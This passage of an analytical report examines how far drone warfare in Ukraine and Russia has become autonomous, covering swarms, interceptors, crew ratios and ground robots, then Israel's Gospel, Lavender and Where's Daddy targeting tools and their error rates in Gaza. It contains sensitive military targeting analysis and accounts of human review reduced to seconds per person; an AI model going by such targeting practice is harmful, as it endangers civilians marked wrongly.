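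Claims about drones that hunt people by themselves are older than any of these systems. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating soldiers in Libya the year before, and that they could attack without a data link. The panel did not show that any had done so, and the manufacturer denied that the drone chose its own targets. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had attacked without human control on a small scale. Outsiders did not examine wreckage or software that could have settled the question in either case.

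Researchers still disagreed in April 2026 about whether any weapon could navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. Euromaidan Press reported that none could yet, based on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. CSIS described the V2U that month as probably able to do so.

Much of the disagreement is about reliability. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely. "Jack", an AI programmer who also works with the National Guard, said that systems able to search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale. A drone that only sometimes finds the right truck could meet the American definition while still being too unreliable for a developer to consider it finished.

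Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War disagreed with CSIS about the facts. She said the automatic decision-making part was still missing and that "we're not really seeing it". The V2Us without modems are evidence against her claim but not proof, since such a drone could be flying to a preset target. The AI Molniya tests began only after these interviews. Recovered code that lists target types is more direct evidence than anything CSIS had in April.

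Some statements that full autonomy does not exist are about whole armies rather than single drones. CSIS called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration in 2025, and in a 2026 report on Russia it found no autonomy across the whole kill chain. Both statements can be true even if a V2U drone picks out a truck on its own, because people still decide which road it searches and prepare it for launch.

### How common such attacks are

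Neither army appears to publish a count of attacks in which software chose the target. Ukraine's reported use of about 3,300 Hornets a month gives a rough upper limit for its side. Even if every Hornet chose its own target and hit it, they would account for less than 2 per cent of the 181,000 targets that Fedorov reported for May 2026. Including all other middle-strike drones on the same assumption, at the top of the production range estimated earlier, would raise the limit to about 6 per cent. These figures exclude FPV drones, whose pilots normally pick the target.

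The true share is probably much lower. The source who spoke to Janes said most Hornet strikes use AI guidance. If "most" means just over half, and the software chose the target in all of those, those strikes would make up about 1 per cent of Ukraine's hits. If operators approve nearly every target, the share is close to zero. Such strikes may still matter disproportionately, because destroying one ammunition truck 100 kilometres behind the front can affect many soldiers.

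Even the total number of Russian Molniyas is uncertain. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2, the twin-engine model, in September 2025. Euromaidan Press puts the number in the Zaporizhzhia direction at no more than 10 a day, or about 300 a month. Production may have grown, and the figures cover different models and areas, but it would be odd for Zaporizhzhia, one of the main testing grounds, to receive only 1 per cent of Beskrestnov's total. If one Molniya in 100 had the AI system, Russia would be losing 300 AI-equipped ones a month by Beskrestnov's figure, but would have launched only 22 in September 2025 by CSIS's.

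A random sample of wreckage would be more useful than another dramatic case. Investigators could record how many Molniyas had no antenna, modem or cable, and how many of those contained software that recognises targets. If they checked 300 wrecks and found no such drone, the true share would probably be below 1 per cent. The sample would have to include ordinary wrecks, which investigators have less reason to collect. It would also exclude drones that explode completely, so the estimate would be reliable only if drones with this software failed to explode about as often as others.

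Mission logs from the Hornet would be better evidence than wreckage because they could show whether an operator confirmed the target and whether the link was working when the drone began its dive. Ukraine has good military reasons to keep the logs secret, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether an operator approved an attack or the software began it alone.

### Predictions of full autonomy

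In April 2026, Walrus expected adoption to increase over the next 18 months, to October 2027. Events since then have largely matched his prediction. Russia has put target selection on the Molniya, and Ukraine has tested its own version in Crimea. But he didn't predict a particular number of drones, so even a modest increase would prove him right.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, warned in 2025 that Ukraine had less than two years to master AI drones before autonomous weapons transformed the battlefield, according to Euromaidan Press. This had not happened by December 2026. People still chose the targets in most drone attacks, and many FPV crews had switched to fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control.

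Fedorov's predictions are harder to test because they have no date. He says in *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) that robotic systems will one day do all the fighting and that no people will be left in the most dangerous zone along the front. The same article describes AI in Ukrainian weapons as still at an early stage in May, and most useful for helping pilots spot hidden tanks. Some Ukrainian commanders consider a rapid change to uncrewed fighting unrealistic.

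Beskrestnov expects Russia to put self-targeting software on Shaheds next. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider. The find shows that Russia is putting capable computers into larger weapons. It doesn't show that the missile selects targets, because the computer can also be used to compare the ground with stored images. In September, Beskrestnov was still describing the Molniya as the drone that searches for its own targets, according to Lenta.ru.

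News reports can make adoption seem more advanced than it is. In October, Radio Svoboda used the headline "Found, hit. Already without an operator" for an article on AI in Ukraine's forces. But the summary below it quotes someone explaining that the software can detect a target a kilometre away and put a square around it before "you" can see it, which seems to describe a person watching a screen.

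McAuliffe (2026), a weapons technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that such drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds to thousands could plausibly be operating within the next few years. Ukraine had already reached those numbers when she wrote this in September 2026 if the Hornet routinely attacks trucks that no operator has approved. If operators still approve nearly every attack, her forecast would require either Russia to produce the AI Molniya in large numbers or Ukraine to produce the drone it tested in Crimea in large numbers.

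## How many people a drone still needs

A drone that can find a target on its own still needs someone to charge its battery, fit its warhead and carry it to the launch site. Ukraine has a strong reason to reduce this work because its army is short of people. In *'We don't have infantry'*, Livingstone (2026) cites analysts who put the shortage at 300,000, and describes sectors where no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Machines and what she calls "the skeleton crews that control them" hold more and more of the line.

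### The crew behind one strike

CSIS counted three to six people for one FPV strike in June 2026, including a pilot for each drone, plus a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. If each person does only one job, a group of *n* drones needs *n* + 3 people, so one reconnaissance drone and one attack drone would take five.

Automating only the flying saves few people on a mission this small. If one pilot handled both drones, the crew would fall from five to four. With ten drones, it would fall from 13 to four, as long as one engineer could still prepare them all in time.

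The estimate also leaves out most of the work before a mission. Workers have to build the drone, and soldiers have to test it, charge its batteries, drive it to the front and carry it to a launch position. Ukraine's forces received about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, or 8,200 a day. If one soldier spent 15 minutes preparing each drone, the work would take about 2,050 hours a day, or some 260 people on eight-hour shifts. The real number must be much higher, because crews are spread along the whole front and spend much of their time waiting for targets.

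Larger drones need far more people. Richard Drake writes in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that older types can take up to 150–200 people each, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. In December 2023, an American crew of two controlled three MQ-9 Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That was four fewer people than three separate crews would have needed. If each Reaper took 150 people in all, the reduction was less than 1 per cent of the total of 450.

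Drones can still save labour overall, partly because nobody has to rescue their pilots. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

So far, software has more clearly reduced the skill pilots need than the number of pilots needed. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous features in 30 minutes to one day, while Drake puts training for a traditional remotely piloted weapon at three to four weeks. These figures are not quite comparable, because learning to use a targeting module is only part of learning to run a mission. But even if every drone still needs a pilot, shorter training helps an army replace the pilots it keeps losing.

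### One pilot for several drones

Heavy bomber drones are well suited to sharing a pilot because they spend most of each mission in transit. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, shares one pilot among up to five bombers. Its targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. Route-planning software flies the bombers, and the pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike.

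The number of drones that one pilot can handle is at most the length of the mission divided by the time each drone needs the pilot. If a bomber flies for 55 minutes and needs the pilot for five, the limit is 11. Five drones is more realistic, since two bombers may arrive together or one may lose its link. Euromaidan Press also reported in 2025 that pilots struggle with more than five drones at once.

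The same calculation gives a much lower limit for FPV drones. At 25 metres per second, an FPV drone covers 10 kilometres in under seven minutes. If the pilot needs four of those minutes to find the target and aim, the pilot has no time for a second drone on the same schedule.

Reconnaissance drones lie in between. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, sells modules that fly a Mavic, a small Chinese quadcopter, to an observation point and bring it back 30 to 40 minutes later. The pilot only turns the camera. The company's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy. If he is right, much of the demand is to save pilots' time on flights that involve no attack.

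One pilot can also control several cargo drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes over each one only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system. The ministry did not say how many people or drones the battalion used before and after, so a larger fleet could explain part of the increase.

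Replacing pilots with software makes each drone more expensive. Chulyk says an AI drone that finds and destroys a target as part of a swarm costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone that can lock onto a target. The AI drone would have to replace three to five piloted ones to justify its price. Chulyk's company argues that it can replace up to ten on difficult missions, which would also save their pilots' time. But he has a product to sell, and on easy missions, where one or two piloted drones are enough, they are cheaper by his own figures.

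### How Swarmer's software divides the work

Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (Militarnyi, 2026) defines a swarm as a group of autonomous systems that carry out a common mission with limited human control, though people often use the word for any large group of drones. The drones in a swarm must exchange information and reassign targets after losses, so a hundred drones on preset routes are only a large salvo, however well timed. By this standard, Russia's mass Shahed attacks are salvos. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones but was not a swarm attack either, because the coordination came from 18 months of human planning.

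Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets drones coordinate an attack among themselves. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night attack by three drones. On such missions, an operator marks a search area, and one drone scouts it, identifies a target and plots a route. The others work out which attacks first and when to release their bombs, and they change the order if a battery runs low. If one drone drops out, the rest take over its tasks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

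Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that the software considers each drone's location, payload and chances of survival when it picks one for a task. Both work for Swarmer, but they do not give the formula. A simple version would multiply each drone's chance of reaching the target by its chance of destroying the target once there. Suppose drone A is close and has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, but has only a few grenades left and a 30 per cent chance of destroying the target. Drone B is further away and has a 70 per cent chance of arriving, but carries a full load and has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the target. A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.56, so the software sends B. If Russian troops shoot B down, the software recalculates without it and sends A.

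The operator still authorises the attack once the drones have found a target, according to The Decoder and to Fink and Westlake, although Cherevko's headline suggests that the drones handle everything. Swarmer mainly automates the coordination between pilots, who would otherwise have to agree by radio on who goes first.

Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) reports that the startup's swarming software cuts the number of people needed from nine to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. Most missions with the software used three drones, so they still needed one person per drone. Some units have launched eight drones at a time. If three people were enough for those missions too, each person handled about 2.7 drones.

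Somebody also has to load the bombs. Swarmer's attacks use large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades, so eight fully loaded drones would carry 200. Software that lets three people control more drones increases the loading work.

It is unclear how common swarm missions are. Swarmer says its software had supported 70,000 operations by September 2025 and more than 100,000 a year later. Yet the reports from 2025 mention only about a hundred swarm missions, which Cherevko attributes to a single unit. Most of the 100,000 operations may have been ordinary flights on which the software planned a route or helped one drone navigate.

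Large swarms also have a communication problem. If every drone exchanges data with every other, *n* drones need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. Three drones need 3, eight need 28, 25 need 300 and 100 need 4,950. Swarmer's drones overloaded their network at one stage by exchanging too much information. Engineers can avoid most of this growth by having each drone exchange data only with its neighbours, but then no drone has up-to-date information on the whole group.

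A self-organising force of hundreds of drones is still only a plan. By September 2025 Swarmer had tested 25 drones together and was preparing to test 100. In August 2026 Veselov was still using groups of three, eight and 25 drones as his examples, and he concluded that neither side had reached swarm warfare at scale. Russia's V2Us seem to react to one another in groups of only six or seven.

### Operators for 1,000 drones

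The ratios reported so far give very different crews for a force with 1,000 drones in the air at once.

| People per drone | Operators needed | Closest reported case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | One FPV strike, three to six people (CSIS) |
| 1 | 1,000 | Three people with three drones (Cherevko) |
| 1 per 5 drones | 200 | One pilot with up to five bombers (Euromaidan Press) |

The last row counts only pilots, so it understates how many people are needed. Adding a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander to each group of five bombers would raise the total from 200 to 800. Keeping 1,000 drones in the air around the clock would then take at least three shifts, or 2,400 people, not counting repair crews. Nobody has shown that any of these ratios would hold for 1,000 drones sharing the same airspace and radio frequencies.

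Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that President Zelensky asked in August for 1,000 long-range drone launches a day against targets in Russia, up from just over 300. These drones fly most of their route themselves, so much of the work is in planning and launching them. If four people took an hour to prepare each drone, preparing 1,000 a day would take 500 people working eight-hour shifts, and better autopilots would not reduce that number.

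### Interceptors

Ukraine has gone furthest in automating attacks on drones. In June 2026, its forces shot down a Shahed drone in the Kharkiv region with an interceptor. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the interceptor automated 95 per cent of the process from launch to impact. The operator still had to select the target with a single click, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*.

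It is unclear whether the 95 per cent refers to time, tasks or something else, and it excludes the work people do to prepare the interceptor before launch. The remaining 5 per cent is the decision to attack. Removing the human from that decision would be a small change to the software, which already shows the target on screen, but it would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

The pressure to take this step is stronger in air defence than elsewhere because people often react too slowly. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones can cut gun crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A jet-powered Geran flying at 550 kilometres per hour covers about 900 metres in that time. A gunner who spends three seconds checking the target has only half as long to shoot.

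Large raids leave the defence short of pilots as well as time. On 28 August 2026, Russia attacked with 96 strike drones, 70 per cent of them jet-powered. If a pilot had to fly one interceptor for ten minutes against each drone, the defence would need 16 hours of piloting, or 16 pilots if the raid lasted an hour and nobody missed. If assigning each interceptor took one five-second click, a single operator could assign all 96 in eight minutes.

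An interceptor's mistakes are also much less likely to kill someone than those of a drone hunting trucks on a public road. A Shahed has nobody aboard, and few harmless objects look or move like one. The Phalanx can be left to fire by itself at missiles for the same reason. If an interceptor chases a bird, usually only the interceptor is lost. Some danger remains because Ukraine's own drones and crewed aircraft use the same sky, and wreckage falls on whatever is below.

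Finding the target is still difficult. A Shahed is small against the sky, and many pilots have to spot it through the interceptor's camera. The Fourth Law's anti-Shahed module detects targets at twice the range of the human eye and marks them, but a pilot still has to fly the interceptor towards the mark. In August, the company's Maksym Savanevskyi predicted that Ukrainian manufacturers would field fully automatic systems against Shaheds by the end of 2026. He has a commercial interest in that forecast because he sells such modules, but the June trial makes it more plausible than most predictions about autonomy.

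### Automatic gun turrets

A gun turret's task is easier than an interceptor's in one respect, because the turret doesn't have to fly. Its software has to find the target, follow it and aim ahead of it. If a drone crosses 500 metres away at 150 metres per second, a bullet averaging 800 metres per second takes about 0.6 seconds to reach it. The drone moves about 94 metres in that time, so the gun has to aim that far ahead. A computer can repeat this calculation many times a second, while a gunner has to judge the distance by eye.

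Ukrainian companies have fitted turrets with target recognition, and CSIS reports that this makes them considerably more precise. Crews can mount the turrets on trucks or ground robots. Ukraine's 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade says it shot down a jet-powered Shahed with a ground robot on 23 November 2026 (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). A third of these drones had evaded interception in October, so Ukraine needs another way to stop them.

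One such success is weak evidence of automation, because a soldier can also aim and fire a robot's gun by remote control. There is less public evidence that Ukrainian turrets choose when to fire than there is for interceptors. Even a fully automatic turret would need people within minutes of opening fire, because a gun that shoots ten rounds a second empties a 100-round box in ten seconds and somebody has to come and reload it.

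### Ground robots and attacks without infantry

In the remotely controlled attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, ground robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while FPV drones supported them from the air. The robots that survived drove back behind Ukrainian lines.

In 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, which he called the first such capture of the war. The Russian soldiers surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. But in September 2025 Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, had told Defense One that Ukrainian units such as Khartiia used armed robots to destroy positions and take prisoners. Whether the 2026 capture was the first may therefore depend on what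 counts as capturing a position.

People almost certainly drove these robots too. CSIS wrote in June 2026 that every ground robot depended on a continuous link to an operator, but the manufacturer DevDroid said in August that its robots can drive themselves across short stretches without a signal before the operator takes over again. Tracks near the front have craters and no markings. Oleh Fedoryshyn of DevDroid compared the problem of driving autonomously there with Tesla's autopilot, which he said took ten years to get working on roads with markings.

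Driving is harder to automate than flying because a drone at 100 metres meets few obstacles, while a ground robot can get stuck in a ditch. Hills and buildings also block the ground robot's radio signal sooner. Bendett says that both armies often use a drone overhead to guide a ground robot to its target. That can take two operators to replace one infantryman, though both can work from somewhere safer.

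DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to remove the driver from ground vehicles. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* covers an experiment in which four vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. There were few enough vehicles for a small team to recover them if they broke down.

Ukraine's robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, about 240 a day. This shows that remote control is good enough for an army to rely on. The count is little evidence of how autonomous the robots are, because it would be the same if people had steered them the whole way.

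### Rearming, repair and supply

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has shown a fielded system that rearms, repairs and resupplies itself. Ground robots and cargo drones carry ammunition and batteries to the front, but people load them and usually unpack the supplies on arrival. Even a reusable bomber drone that flies its whole route alone needs someone to reload it and recharge or replace its battery before it can attack again.

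Attempts to automate this work can create more of it. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots caused technical problems and required more people. A soldier can clear a jammed latch or straighten a bent propeller in seconds, but an automatic launcher needs a mechanism to handle each of these faults and people to maintain those mechanisms.

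Drones also need new parts to stay useful. Justin Bronk and Jack Watling of RUSI, quoted by Drake, found in 2024 that a drone's software, sensors and radios need updating every six to 12 weeks as the enemy adapts. Developers can send new software to thousands of drones at once, and AI can write much of it, but technicians still have to open each drone to change a radio or a camera. A force that lost its technicians could keep using the drones it had already prepared, but each month fewer of them would work against the latest jammers.

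## Israeli software that proposes targets

In the Gaza war, which began after the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel of 7 October 2023, Israel's army used software that sorts intelligence data and proposes buildings and people to attack. This automates an earlier step than the software on Ukrainian and Russian drones, which mostly helps a weapon reach something that a person has already chosen. In Israel's case, people approve the proposed targets, and crewed aircraft bomb many of them.

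Reports describe three main tools. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets, Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants, and Where's Daddy alerts officers when a listed person has come home. Most of what is known about their use comes from one journalist, Yuval Abraham, who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. His article *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. All these sources were anonymous, and the Israeli military denies important parts of what they said.

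| | The Gospel | Lavender | Where's Daddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Surveillance and other intelligence data | Data on most of Gaza's residents, and lists of known militants | Names of listed people, and phone locations |
| Output | Structures to attack | A rating from 1 to 100 for each person | An alert when a listed person enters a house |
| Threshold | None reported | Officers set it and often changed it | None reported |
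| Human step, according to officers | A quick look before each attack | A check that the target is male | An officer marks the house for bombing |
| Human step, according to the military | An analyst examines the proposal, an intelligence officer approves it and a commander decides | The same | Not described |

### A shortage of targets

In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, called people a "bottleneck". He argued that they could not produce enough targets per day during a war, no matter how many of them an army assigned to the work.

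The best-known figures for the software's effect come from Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff. He said in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new AI-based system generated 100 a day in the May 2021 war. Over the 11-day war, that rate would have produced about 1,100 targets, or 22 years' worth at the old rate. But Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 51 days in 2014, years before the new system, so the old rate can't cover everything the army found to attack. Kochavi probably had quiet years or a particular kind of target in mind.

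The number of targets struck is a better guide to how much changed. +972 Magazine compiled these figures, mostly from military statements:

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources told Abraham that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days and then averaged about 410 a day for the next 30. The pace later fell. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported more than 3,500 strikes, or about 250 a day, in the two weeks after a truce ended on 1 December.

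Software probably did more to sustain this pace than to start it. Half of the targets in the first five days were what the army calls power targets, such as high-rises and public buildings. The army approved general use of Lavender only about two weeks into the war.

The government also wanted more strikes than the army had targets for. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he reportedly said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the missing targets and made the scale of the killing possible. The account supports the first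 claim better than the second, because a prime minister who didn't care about targets might have demanded heavy bombing even without the software.

### The Gospel

The Gospel combines data from many sources and recommends structures to attack, including militants' homes. Human Rights Watch (2024) found less information about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender does, but thinks both probably use the same kind of machine learning.

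Each target file includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill, and the army sets a limit on that number. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. Raising the limit to 20 would let them attack many more homes without any new evidence about the people inside.

One former intelligence officer said a person checked the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Another source worked in the Targets Administrative Division, a unit the army created in 2019, with hundreds of staff. He described it as a factory where people followed a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt judged by how many targets they produced.

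### Lavender

Lavender rates people instead of buildings. Developers gave it data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. It learned which characteristics these members shared and searched for them in the rest of the population. Sariel's book lists characteristics that a "target machine" of this kind could use, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

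Human Rights Watch identified the likely method from a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI. It is called positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of both classes, for instance trucks and tanks. Here the army has a list of known militants and a large unlabelled population that contains both civilians and unknown militants. In the standard version, the software first estimates how likely a person with characteristics *x* is to be on the list, and then corrects for the militants missing from it:

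*P*(militant given *x*) = *P*(listed given *x*) / *c*

Here *c* is the share of all militants who are on the list. Suppose 5 per cent of people with a certain pattern of phone calls are on the list. If the list contains a tenth of all militants, the formula gives someone with that pattern a 50 per cent chance of being a militant. If it contains a fifth, the chance is 25 per cent. The army could not know *c* exactly, because *c* depends on how many militants the army had failed to find.

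The formula also depends on the listed militants being typical of the unlisted ones, which was doubtful in Gaza. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, yet these were the people Lavender was supposed to find. Another source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Training on their communications would make the software more likely to mark civilians with similar habits.

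Officers chose the rating at which a person became a potential target. B. said they lowered it on days when they were short of targets and their superiors were shouting at them for more. Four of Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak, and that the number changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software marked police officers and civil defence staff.

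### The 10 per cent error rate

The army approved the general use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. If the same 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, the army had wrongly marked about 3,700.

This would be a low number for software that rated nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Wrongly marking 1 per cent of civilians would have put about 23,000 of them on the list.

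The true number of mistakes may well have been higher. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, but Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every militant in the territory. It seems more likely that the list used a wider definition of a militant or contained more mistakes.

The size of the sample matters less. If staff checked 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Lowering the threshold could have a larger effect, because it adds people who resemble known militants less. Suppose a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and a lower one adds 17,000 more, 30 per cent of them wrongly. The longer list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19 per cent, even though the original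 check was accurate.

### Where's Daddy

Lavender listed people but not their locations. Where's Daddy and similar programs tracked the phones of thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them arrived home. Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to attack junior militants at home, where their families usually were too, because the militants were easier to locate there than during military activity.

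Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. The organization warns that locating a phone is not accurate enough to show that a particular person is in a particular house, because people in a war lend, lose and exchange phones. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home.

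When one tool's output feeds another, their errors combine. If Lavender were right about 90 per cent of people and the home alerts were independently right 90 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of the resulting strikes would hit the home of an actual militant while he was there. The figure for the alerts is an illustration, since there is no published error rate for them.

Software also helped estimate how many civilians were nearby. Human Rights Watch describes a fourth tool, which divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone locations to track how many residents had left each one. Officers told journalists that the army used this information to help decide what it could attack in each block and with which weapons. But Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, so many phones were probably dead. If a block once had 400 active phones and 80 remained, the software might estimate that 80 per cent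 of residents had left. If half of the remaining residents could not charge their phones, only 60 per cent would have left.

### Twenty seconds per person

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He only had to make sure that the target was a man, for example by listening to a recorded voice, because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women.

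At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in less than three days. If each review took an hour, a hundred officers would need more than nine working weeks.

Yet lack of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews. Fifty 20-second checks take about 17 minutes. Five-minute checks would have taken B. just over four hours a day, which seems possible unless he had many other duties. B. himself said that officers had checked more carefully at first but stopped doing so once they found that the software was usually right. Another source said that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time.

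The check could remove only women. If a tenth of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, it would have removed those 370 and left 3,330 men. The only comparable protection for civilian men was a separate check on how many other people the strike would kill.

Only B. gave the 20-second figure, although other sources also described the check on the target's sex. The figure covers only that check. B. said that an examination of expected civilian deaths followed, so the whole approval took longer.

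### The military's reply

The military answered the claims about Lavender in April 2024, in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

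| Claim | Basis | Military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender predicts who is a militant | Abraham's sources; similar software in a lecture and book by Unit 8200 commanders | Denies using AI for this |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | Says the database is not a list of people eligible for attack; gives no number |
| About 10 per cent were wrong | Officers' account of an internal check | Says the tools reduce errors; gives no rate |
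| Officers checked only that the target was male | Several officers | Says an analyst must examine each target independently |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers | Says officers assess each strike individually |

The denial that the military uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is the hardest to believe. In the 2023 presentation, Unit 8200's head of data science described software that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. His team, which first used the software in the 2021 war, ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions. The denial could be true if the army had stopped using the software before the statement, but there is no mention of that in the statement.

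The military has also shifted its emphasis from speed to human control when describing the Gospel. In November 2023 it advertised a system that "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". It now says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research and cannot generate targets on its own. The two descriptions are compatible if an analyst examines every suggestion.

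It is harder to judge who is right about the approvals. Much of the military's reply concerns what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. These could both be true, since a rule requiring an independent examination could exist even if nobody followed it. But Abraham's sources also said the army had permitted them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. This contradicts the military, and neither side has published an order or review records that would settle the dispute.

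Abraham and Szor have since interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for a documentary they describe in *'NAZA'* (2026). The documentary's title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles, and Abraham helped collect all of it, so the interviews are not 24 new, independent confirmations.

The Israeli army rejected the soldiers' accounts in the film, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA* that in October Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution of soldiers in the film. The order helps explain why the soldiers would not give their names, though it doesn't confirm what they said.

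### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Human Rights Watch cites studies, including some of military systems, in which people examined automated outputs less carefully and kept relying on them even when other information contradicted them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that automation bias is a particular risk when people work quickly and under pressure, as Israeli officers did.

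But officers may have relied on the software in Gaza because they had to. Abraham's sources said that superiors asked them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Training can make officers more sceptical, but this helps little if they lack the time or authority to act on their doubts.

A fairly accurate system also makes careful review look wasteful. Suppose reviewers of 37,000 names catch half of the 3,700 mistakes but also reject a tenth of the 33,300 real militants. They would spare 1,850 wrongly listed people and many of their relatives, but lose 3,330 real targets. A commander who cared mainly about the number of targets would be tempted to drop the review. One source described this attitude, saying that the army treated mistakes "statistically".

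B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit had lost someone on 7 October. Grieving analysts working at the same speed might have made a worse list than the software did, but neither the military nor Abraham's sources have given an error rate for targets that people chose without software. Under the older procedure for targeting a senior commander, officers had to cross-check the evidence about him, which would probably have caught many of Lavender's mistakes. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the evidence suggests that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

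### Language models, Lebanon and Iran
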